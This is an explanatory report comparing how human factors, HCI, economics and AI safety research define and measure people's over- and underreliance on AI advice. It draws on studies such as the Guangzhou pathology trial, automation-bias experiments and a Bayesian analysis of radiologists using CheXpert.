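# How disciplinary divisions shape which human-AI failures get counted

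## What a reliance failure is and who studies it

A reliance failure occurs when a person working with artificial intelligence (AI) accepts its mistakes or rejects its good advice. Human factors researchers, economists and AI safety researchers all study these failures, but the three fields started from different problems and use different definitions and measures. As a result, a decision that researchers in one field count as a failure can go uncounted in another.

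A trial in Guangzhou, China, shows the kind of decision at issue. A pathologist opens a digitised slide of lung tissue, of the kind surgeons send during an operation to find out whether a growth is cancer. The screen also shows an AI model's prediction, benign or malignant. The pathologist studies the tissue and enters a diagnosis. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight pathologists each read 658 cases across four diagnostic tasks, once with the model's prediction and once without it, four weeks apart. This produced 5,264 AI-assisted decisions that the researchers could check against reference diagnoses.

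### Four outcomes

The model's advice was right or wrong, and the pathologist followed it or did not. The counts below follow from Guo and colleagues' published results.

| | Pathologist followed the advice | Pathologist did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (5,144 decisions) | 4,800: appropriate reliance | 344: underreliance |
| Advice wrong (120 decisions) | 93: overreliance | 27: appropriate reliance |

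Reliance means acting on an AI system's output. Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring one that would have improved the decision. Appropriate reliance means following the output when it is right and one's own judgment when the output is wrong.

In Guangzhou, underreliance was almost four times as common as overreliance by raw count. But the model gave wrong advice only 120 times, and the pathologists followed it in 77.5% of those cases, while they rejected correct advice less than 7% of the time. Someone who saw only the counts would form a quite different opinion of these pathologists from someone who saw only the rates.

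The table also leaves out cases where nobody could mark the AI's answer right or wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect outputs or delegating decisions inappropriately. Someone who lets a chatbot decide whether to end their marriage may be overrelying on it under the second part of this definition.

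Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, raise a deeper objection to the usual definition of "appropriate" reliance, which judges people by results they could not have known. They imagine two loan applications with identical details, on which the AI gives the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so under that definition the same act of reliance is appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever party was more likely to be right.

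In the Guangzhou data, the model was right in 97.7% of decisions and the pathologists, working alone, in 83.2%. By that standard, an unsure pathologist who deferred to the model was making a good choice, including in many of the 93 cases where deferring led to a wrong answer. But which choice has the better chance of being right depends on what the person knows. A pathologist who spots something odd on a particular slide may have good reason to overrule a model with an excellent average, and one who misjudges how their own accuracy compares with the model's will defer at the wrong times. Grading by results is cruder but requires only the correct answers, which is probably why it remains the normal practice.

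### Trust is something else

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See draw a distinction between trust and reliance that later researchers still cite. They treat reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A person's beliefs about a machine influence their trust in it, and that trust influences whether they intend to use it, but they act on the intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

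A person can also act on a system's output with little or no trust in it, which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2024) discusses as "reliance without trust". A physician who accepts a medical AI's predictions is relying on it, regardless of how the physician feels about it.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a more recent study of how people choose among AI advisors, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, which in Lee and See's scheme would be closer to an intention than an attitude. But it still uses "reliance" only for what people do.

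Researchers cannot count failures from a trust questionnaire, because it does not show where any individual decision belongs in the table above. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this criticism of much of the literature in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. A user may report high trust in a system that happens to agree with them, but this does not show whether they can tell its good advice from its bad.

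### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of this vocabulary dates to 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into four kinds. *Use* means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads operators to monitor a machine badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse. *Abuse* occurs when designers automate a function, and managers install the result, without due regard for the effects on operators, who are left with whatever tasks the machine does not do.

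Parasuraman and Riley attributed much disuse to false alarms. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, and a warning system catches every such fault but also goes off on 1% of healthy flights. Crews will hear about ten false alarms for each true one. If they learn to ignore the alarm, they will appear to be rejecting a machine that never misses a fault, but part of the cause is that whoever set the alarm's threshold didn't consider how rare the fault was. Parasuraman and Riley therefore held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

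Later researchers adopted only parts of the typology. Lee and See built their review around misuse and disuse. They illustrated misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its crew let a faulty navigation system carry it off course for 24 hours, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Two decades later, Ibrahim and colleagues equated misuse with overreliance and disuse with underreliance. They linked underreliance to "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than the alternative, often after seeing it make a mistake. Their summary omits abuse. In AI safety, however, "misuse" now usually refers to people using AI to do deliberate harm.

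Losing the category of "abuse" matters more than the change in terminology. The four-outcome table describes one person facing one piece of advice, so it has no cell for a manager's decisions. If a hospital installed a diagnostic model and then halved the time allowed for each slide, a researcher using the table would classify the resulting errors as overreliance by the pathologists.

### Three fields and their starting problems

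Human factors research studies how people work with machines and equipment, and it first examined reliance among operators of automated machinery. A late-1990s report from the US National Academies reviewed more than a decade of research on cockpit automation, which had found subtle and sometimes unexpected effects on crew performance. Researchers found similar effects in medicine, ground transport, process control and shipping. The field typically studies trained people monitoring a system that is nearly always right, and its main concern is typically automation bias, the habit of following automated advice instead of checking for oneself. Its journals include *Human Factors*, which published both the 1997 typology and Lee and See's review.

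This report groups human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how designers should build interfaces, with human factors. HCI has its own conferences, but it took over many of the older field's concepts and measures, including trust in automation and the pairing of misuse with disuse. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that objectively measured appropriate reliance on AI, and the 22 they selected came largely from HCI outlets such as CHI, the field's main conference. The people studied had changed more than the concepts had, with 20 of the 22 studies using novices rather than professionals such as airline crews.

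Economists begin with a decision-maker who has some information and loses something by being wrong. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), the decision-maker is a radiologist who must say whether a patient has a condition. The radiologist has private evidence, such as a reading of the X-ray, and may also receive an AI prediction. A false alarm and a missed disease do different amounts of harm, so the right decision depends on both the probability of disease and how much worse one error is than the other. Someone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm should act once the odds of disease exceed one to ten.

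Economists compare a person's decision with the Bayesian benchmark, the decision that person would make after combining all available information correctly by the rules of probability. A failure is a departure from that benchmark. It can happen, for instance, when people give AI information too little weight relative to their own, which economists call automation neglect. This research appears in economics journals and, often years earlier, in working-paper series. Agarwal and colleagues released a version of the radiology study through the National Bureau of Economic Research in 2023.

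AI safety research starts from the case where an AI may be better at a task than the person supervising it. A programmer asked to approve ten thousand lines of machine-written code, for example, may be unable to find the flaw in them, even with more time. The field is therefore interested in scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided. Ibrahim and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, argue that overreliance will not fade as AI improves, because a more capable system's remaining errors are more convincing and so harder to detect. AI safety researchers publish at machine-learning conferences, as preprints and in AI companies' own reports.

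This last problem undermines the table in a way the other two do not, because sorting decisions into its rows requires knowing whether the advice was right. Guo and colleagues had reference diagnoses. Agarwal and colleagues lacked a definitive test for most of the chest conditions they studied, so they pooled the judgments of five experienced specialists. Someone supervising an AI that outperforms every available specialist has no such panel and may not know which row a decision belongs in.

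### How a failure comes to count

For comparing these fields, a failure counts when researchers have named it, found a way to measure it, and recorded it in a study, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule for comparing AI systems) or a collection of incidents. A failure can drop out at any of these steps, and abuse largely dropped out at the naming step.

Studies that measure reliance failures do not count every error a person makes after receiving AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. They counted automation bias only where wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, and reported a rate of 7%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same restriction to overreliance, and counts underreliance only where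 a person starts out wrong, receives correct advice and does not change their answer. The restriction on overreliance makes sense because agreement with the AI is poor evidence of reliance on it if the person would have made the same mistake alone.

But the restriction cuts overreliance in the Guangzhou results from 93 cases to 12, because in the other 81 the pathologist who matched the model's error had already been wrong without the model. Underreliance falls only from 344 cases to 324. Pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong prediction in 12 of 34 opportunities (35%) and kept an incorrect diagnosis against a right prediction in 324 of 797 (41%). These rates are much closer together than the earlier 77.5% and 7%.

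These figures are somewhat uncertain because 34 is a small number and the unaided diagnosis came from a separate session. In 20 cases, a pathologist who had been right without the AI was wrong with it, even though the model was right. This looks like the ordinary inconsistency of people reading a hard slide twice.

Experimenters also decide how many chances people get to fail. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with simulated AI advice. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. This is strong evidence that bad advice can mislead experts. But the 30% error rate is about thirteen times the one in Guangzhou, and the number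 of mistakes in such an experiment can't be used to estimate the number in a clinic.

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported a measure of overreliance and 8 a measure of underreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues went through 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and labelled them for overreliance but not underreliance. Benk and colleagues assembled 1,156 articles on trust in AI and excluded studies that measured reliance without trust. That was reasonable for a review of trust, but anyone who used their collection as a map of research on human-AI failures would miss those studies of behaviour.

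Some researchers deliberately leave out underreliance. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), which concerns community health workers in India, argues that a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and supervisors, so the patient gets the existing standard of care, but accepting a wrong answer may lead her to give the wrong dose. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) also focuses on overreliance but acknowledges that a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis may cause preventable deaths.

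The disagreement depends on how good the fallback is. The caution seems right where existing care is good and the AI is unreliable. But underreliance can be the more frequent error. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that teams answering questions alongside AI missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. In Guangzhou, the existing standard of care was a pathologist working alone, who got about 85 more diagnoses wrong in every thousand than a pathologist with the model.

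## How human factors research measures reliance failures

Human factors researchers usually measure reliance failures by giving people a machine that is nearly always right, making it go wrong a few times, and recording what the people do. They had reason to expect such failures long before today's AI, since Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them.

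Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch for rare faults and take control when one occurs. Vigilance experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. An operator who takes over in an emergency is also out of practice, because the machine normally does the work, and has to figure out what state the process is in.

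Bainbridge saw a further problem with asking people to check a machine's decisions. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator. If it weighs more variables than a person can, and weighs them faster, nobody can check its decisions in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

### Errors of omission and commission

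Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment on reliance failures that she and two colleagues published in 1999. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Eight short trials included 100 of these events in total. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid missed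 six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, which is 65% of the opportunities rather than 65% of the students. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

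Yet the students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 routine events and about six fewer on the twelve staged failures. At those rates, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on roughly one event in five. The rates probably would not hold exactly, since people tend to rely less on a machine that fails more often.

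Skitka had no comparison group for errors of commission, because people without the automated aid received no wrong instruction to follow. But people can make the same mistake for other reasons. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, as did 25% of those who used a traditional checklist.

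These scores also give people little credit for catching a machine's mistakes. A student who overruled a wrong instruction was only recorded as making one fewer error. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the field more generally for treating variation in human performance as a liability to control, when most of its remedies depend on people's ability to adapt.

### Complacency

Complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. The classic experiment is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engines for malfunctions, and had to step in when it missed one. The routine's reliability stayed at a constant high or low level for some participants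 and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability kept changing. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

An operator can miss a failure without being complacent. Moray and Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that an operator with several things to watch should look only occasionally at one that rarely fails, and will therefore miss some failures even with an ideal strategy. They argued that researchers should instead compare how often people look with how often they ought to look. This is a good objection, but it makes measurement much harder because researchers have to work out the ideal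 rate.

Researchers still disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are distinct. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), linked complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, but treated the two as overlapping. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, used the terms interchangeably. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish cases by what the person knew. In "weak" automation bias, people follow the machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence. In the "strong" form, they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A researcher who records only the final decision cannot tell which form occurred.

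Both forms require that contrary evidence was available. Jovchevski and colleagues apply this requirement to reports that Israeli analysts approved AI-generated military targets after only seconds of scrutiny. If the analysts had no reasonable time to check, they argue, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. That seems a fair way to assign blame, but a count of automation bias would then exclude errors that the worst working conditions can produce, much as the four-outcome table has no place for what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse.

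### Calibration

Lee and See argued that people's trust in a machine should match what it can do, a match they called calibration. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse.

They added that trust should also have good *resolution*, meaning that it rises and falls with the system's capabilities. Suppose a diagnostic system is right 98% of the time on clear images and 70% of the time on blurred ones. A doctor who expects 90% accuracy on every image may be about right on average, but will trust the system too little on clear images and too much on blurred ones. *Specificity* means that trust attaches to a particular part of the system, or to the system at a particular time, and not just to the machine as a whole.

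Calibration is hard to measure because trust and capability have different units. If a user rates their trust in a system at 5 out of 7 and the system is 94% accurate, there is no obvious way to decide whether the two match. Asking people to estimate the system's accuracy solves this problem but captures only part of what Lee and See meant by trust.

A person's estimate of an aid's reliability does not necessarily predict their behaviour. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust as a state without misuse or disuse. In Skitka's experiment, students who used the aid estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They also underestimated how often its instructions were correct. By these estimates, they trusted the aid too little, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions.

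### Signal detection

A person can accept a lot of wrong advice because they cannot tell that it is wrong or because they accept nearly everything. Signal detection, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, separates these two causes by treating wrong advice as the signal to detect.

A hit is rejecting advice that is wrong, and a false alarm is rejecting advice that is right. Accepting wrong advice, or overreliance, is a miss. Let H be the share of wrong advice that the person rejects, and F the share of right advice that they reject. Then:

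- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the person rejects right and wrong advice equally often, and a higher value means they are better at telling right advice from wrong. The value of c is positive if they lean towards accepting advice and negative if they lean towards rejecting it.

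In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe drugs for nine simulated patients each. The software gave accurate alerts for three patients and no alerts for another three. For the remaining three, it flagged a safe drug and failed to flag a harmful one. The students could look up every drug in a reference work, and the researchers told them to double-check the alerts.

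Students withheld the safe drug after 64.3% of the false alerts, so their hit rate was 35.7%. They overrode 8.3% of the correct alerts. These two rates give a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about 0.9. The absence of an alert also implies that a drug is safe to prescribe. Students caught 22.2% of the harmful drugs that the software failed to flag, and withheld 5.3% of the safe drugs that it correctly left unflagged, for a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 1.2. They were therefore slightly worse at detecting a missing alert than a false one, and more inclined to follow the software when it gave no alert.

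These figures pool all the students and don't show why they failed. Many of the students who missed a harmful drug that the alerts failed to flag would probably have missed it anyway, because students without alerts missed 49.1% of such drugs.

Accepting most wrong advice can even be the best policy for someone who has trouble recognising it. If p is the share of advice that is wrong, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is:

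c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

Suppose a person with a d′ of 1 receives advice that is wrong one time in twenty. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally bad, this person does best by accepting more than 99% of the wrong advice, because catching more of it would mean rejecting too much right advice. If accepting wrong advice is nineteen times as bad as rejecting right advice, the best criterion drops to zero, and the person catches 69% of the wrong advice and rejects 31% of the right advice. A raw overreliance rate would make the same person look hopeless in the first case and fairly careful in the second.

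### The measures used in HCI

In most HCI experiments, participants give an answer, see the AI's advice, and can then answer again. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of their 22 studies. It lets researchers measure how the advice changed a decision, and several measures are based on it.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers | Whether the AI was right, and whether the person would have agreed anyway |
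| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement | Whether switching was a good idea |
| Weight of advice | Distance from first to final estimate ÷ distance from first estimate to advice | Whether the advice was any good |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice | Every case where the advice was wrong |
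| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice | Every case where the person started out wrong |

Suppose two people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and initially disagree with the AI on 20 of them. The AI is right on ten of the 20 and wrong on the other ten. Anna switches to the AI's answer on the ten where it is right, and Ben switches on the ten where it is wrong. Both have an agreement fraction of 90% and a switch fraction of 50%, but Anna ends up with 20 more correct answers.

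In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer and colleagues (2023) introduced two measures of how people use AI advice after giving a first answer of their own. Relative AI reliance is how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people whose first answer was right keep it when the advice is wrong. Someone who switches only when the advice is right scores 100% on both, and someone who switches only when it is wrong scores zero on both. Researchers need the two numbers together because someone who always switches scores 100% for AI reliance and zero for self-reliance, while someone who never switches gets the reverse.

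Weight of advice measures reliance on advice in numerical estimates. If someone guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50, the weight is 0.5. The weight is the same whether the true answer was 40, in which case the advice did harm, or 60, in which case the person should have moved further. Because the formula ignores the direction of the change, someone who reacts against the advice and changes their guess to 30 also scores 0.5. If the first guess equals the advice, the formula divides by zero.

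A person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues' two measures use only four, because they exclude every case where the person and the AI were both right or both wrong at the start. This avoids blaming the AI for errors that people would have made alone, but it also excludes cases where wrong advice reassured someone who might otherwise have reconsidered. The scheme that Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view names all eight combinations, but only two of their studies used it.

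The two-step procedure may also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. People who have committed to an answer have already thought about the problem and may be reluctant to change their minds. Most people who use an AI at work don't have to write down their own answer first.

The review found little consensus. Ten of the 22 studies used the older approach of counting acceptances of wrong advice and rejections of right advice, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The most common measure was the accuracy of the final decision, used in 16 studies, which shows whether people did well but not whether they relied on the AI sensibly. Eight studies reported agreement and eight reported switching. Both are probably more common in the wider literature, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that reported no better measure.

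Even "overreliance" has no single formula. The older approach, as Raees and Papangelis describe it, counts every final acceptance of wrong advice. Their own formula counts only right answers that people changed to wrong ones, and divides them by all initial disagreements, including those where the AI was right. Ben gave in to wrong advice every time he initially disagreed with it, yet his overreliance rate under this formula is only 50%.

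The experiments were also rather unlike most people's work. They averaged about 309 participants, mostly crowd workers, who did tasks such as classifying birds, judging hotel reviews and navigating mazes. Seven of the 22 used a simulated AI. Nearly all the tasks had a fixed right answer, so the measures do not transfer easily to a chatbot's long reply, which may be partly right.

### The multitasking assumption

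Participants in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment monitored the machine well when they had nothing else to do. Many human factors researchers went further, claiming that automation bias occurs only when people juggle several tasks. On that view, a radiologist reading one scan with one AI system is not at risk, so there is little reason to test for the bias in that setting. The field's usual laboratory task, in which people steer while they watch gauges, required multitasking, so it could not have shown that the assumption was wrong.

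*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) compared human factors and health-care studies to test the prevailing view that automation bias occurs only when people multitask. Lyell and Coiera identified 890 papers from 1983 to 2015. Forty met their criteria, and only six of those were in health care. They found automation bias in single tasks as well. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and checking whether the machine was right took a lot of work. They suggested that mental load matters more than the number of tasks.

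The finding about single tasks looks solid, though few of the studies behind it tested statistically whether people with the automation made more errors than a comparison group. The prescribing experiment did, and it supports the finding. In its simplest scenarios, without interruptions, students missed 79.2% of the harmful drugs when the software failed to warn them, compared with 45.8% when they had no software support.

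The mental load explanation is less secure. Lyell and colleagues also interrupted some students partway through a prescription, and gave them some scenarios with 17 pieces of information instead of six. Neither change affected automation bias. But the extra information also barely affected students working without alerts, who missed 48.3% of the harmful drugs in the complex scenarios. It may not have made the job much harder, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about load.

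Romeo and Conti accepted the correction in their review of 35 more recent studies, but their own search criteria could also limit the count. They looked for work on automation bias or overreliance, so a study of people who rejected good advice would not have qualified on that basis. They also excluded conference proceedings, where much HCI research is published.

### Skill loss over time

All of these measures require a machine that gives advice or is supposed to raise an alarm, so they cannot detect failures that appear only when the machine is switched off. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgment in a particular instance, from longer-term dependence that can erode people's skills. Bainbridge had warned of a similar problem among plant operators who no longer ran their plants by hand.

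In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

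The share of examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other things may have changed between the two periods. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill.

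Colonoscopies performed with AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of cases, which was still below the earlier rate without it. Something unrelated to skill, such as workload or the mix of patients, may have lowered detection both with and without AI. Or the doctors may have become worse at the task, and the AI made up only part of the loss. They may also have kept their skill but, having grown used to the AI's help, paid less attention on days without it. That would be closer to complacency than to skill loss. Separating these explanations would take a trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for some months and then tested both groups without it.

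## How economics measures reliance failures

Economists measure reliance failures against the Bayesian benchmark, so they can find a failure even when both the AI and the person were right. A radiologist who gives a good AI prediction too little weight has departed from the benchmark regardless of the final diagnosis, although this may do no harm.

### Why extra information cannot hurt

Suppose a radiologist looks at an X-ray and thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, or odds of one to four. An AI then flags the image. It flags images with the disease four times as often as images without it, and its flags are independent of what the radiologist has already seen. By Bayes' rule, the radiologist should multiply the odds by four, which makes them even, or a 50% chance of disease.

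Whether this should change the decision depends on how much worse it is to miss the disease than to raise a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the radiologist should order follow-up at any probability above 10%, and would do so with or without the flag, so ignoring the AI does no harm. If a miss is only twice as bad, the cut-off is one in three. A radiologist who ignores the flag and sends the patient home then runs a 50% chance of a miss, when ordering follow-up would have meant a 50% chance of a false alarm. On average, ignoring the flag adds half as much harm as one false alarm.

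Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, set out the general argument. They define what an AI's output is worth to a person who already knows something:

Value of the AI = (lowest expected loss using the person's own information) − (lowest expected loss using both)

This value can't be negative, because someone who has both kinds of information can always ignore the AI and do as well as before. The AI may still mislead them in a particular case, but it can't make their decisions worse on average if they use it correctly. This assumes that reading the output takes no time or effort. The benefit people get in practice is this value minus what they lose by using the AI badly. So if AI help makes someone's decisions worse on average, they must be using it badly, and economists can establish this without identifying any particular decision where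 it happened.

### The radiology experiment

Agarwal and colleagues applied this test to 227 radiologists, most of whom they recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists diagnosed past patients from Stanford's hospital system under four conditions: with the chest X-ray alone, with the X-ray and AI predictions, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, and with all three. The history included information such as the treating doctor's notes and lab results. The predictions came from CheXpert, a model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. CheXpert did not use the clinical history.

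For each condition on a list, the radiologists used a slider to report the probability that the patient had it, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most saw each patient only once. Another 68 read the same patients both with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how a prediction changed a radiologist's opinion of the same case.

The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities around the heart and the centre of the chest. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's reading would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so working together could have improved accuracy.

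The radiologists didn't get that gain, as AI help did not significantly improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the predictions did influence them, cutting the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. They could also make good use of other information, since the clinical history brought their answers 4% closer to the correct ones.

Average performance was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a probability close to zero, and worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. People who followed the Bayesian benchmark would not have done worse with mid-range probabilities, because they could have ignored any uninformative prediction.

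### How radiologists weighed the predictions

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues adapted an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

log(odds reported with AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if they didn't. It was four in the example above. The number b is the weight a radiologist gives to the AI, and d is the weight they give to their own evidence. A radiologist who follows the Bayesian benchmark has b and d both equal to 1, and works out the likelihood ratio given what they already know about the patient.

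| Error | Definition | Can it make AI help harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | b is greater than d | Yes |
| Automation neglect | b is less than d | Not by itself, if d is 1 |
| Signal dependence neglect | Treating the AI's prediction and one's own reading as independent evidence | Yes |

In economics, automation bias therefore depends on relative weight, whereas in human factors it means following a machine instead of checking for oneself. Economists also call the error in the last row correlation neglect, at least in its simpler forms.

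In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and radiologists treated the two sources as independent. They showed both automation neglect and signal dependence neglect. With those weights, the radiologist who began at 20% and should have moved to 50% would move to only about 30%.

Automation neglect can't explain the harm, though. People who adjust their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough will either stick with their original decision or switch when a perfect reasoner would also switch. They miss some of the AI's benefit but do no worse than without it.

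Signal dependence neglect can make people adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and a well-calibrated AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, that is concerning because it is twice the usual rate. But the radiologist has already noticed a shadow on the X-ray, and the AI usually gives images with such a shadow 60%. The 30% prediction is therefore reassuring and should lower the radiologist's estimate, but a radiologist who treats it as independent of the shadow will raise their estimate instead.

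Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the AI as independent evidence implied a change in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, the AI made the radiologists' probabilities less accurate by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 52.4%, the implied change was in the right direction but too large, and accuracy fell by about 0.03. In the remaining 25.1%, it was in the right direction and not too large, and accuracy improved by almost 0.10. Weighted by frequency, these effects nearly cancel out, which is why the average showed no benefit.

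### Who should read the X-ray

The researchers then asked who should make each diagnosis: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. Their rule uses the AI's prediction to choose the option that minimises the cost of wrong decisions plus the cost of any radiologist's time, about $10 per case. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm was typically half as bad as a miss.

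For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Radiologists who followed the Bayesian benchmark would work with the AI far more often. But if a miss cost $10,000, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would spend time on the reading only to agree with it.

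This result is surprising if one assumes that a person with an AI must do at least as well as a person without one. It follows from the mistakes these radiologists made, so training that corrected those mistakes would change it, but the researchers did not test any such training. They also considered one condition at a time and did not study how radiologists might behave once they knew a computer was choosing which cases to send them.

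### How far to trust these results

The claim that the AI beat 78% of radiologists depends on whose answers count as correct. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced their specialist panel with the pooled readings of the other radiologists in the experiment, who had the clinical history but no AI, the model dropped from the 78th percentile to the 43rd. The two standards agreed on 88.9% of cases, so disagreement about a small share of patients moved the AI from clearly above the typical radiologist to slightly below. The finding that AI help had no average benefit is more secure, since it held under several alternative standards.

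The setting was artificial in some ways. The patients had already been diagnosed, the radiologists moved sliders instead of writing reports, and none of them used the AI long enough to learn from experience how it tended to behave. But the radiologists in the study were about as accurate as those who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. The updating model calls for more caution than the main comparison because the researchers did not preregister it.

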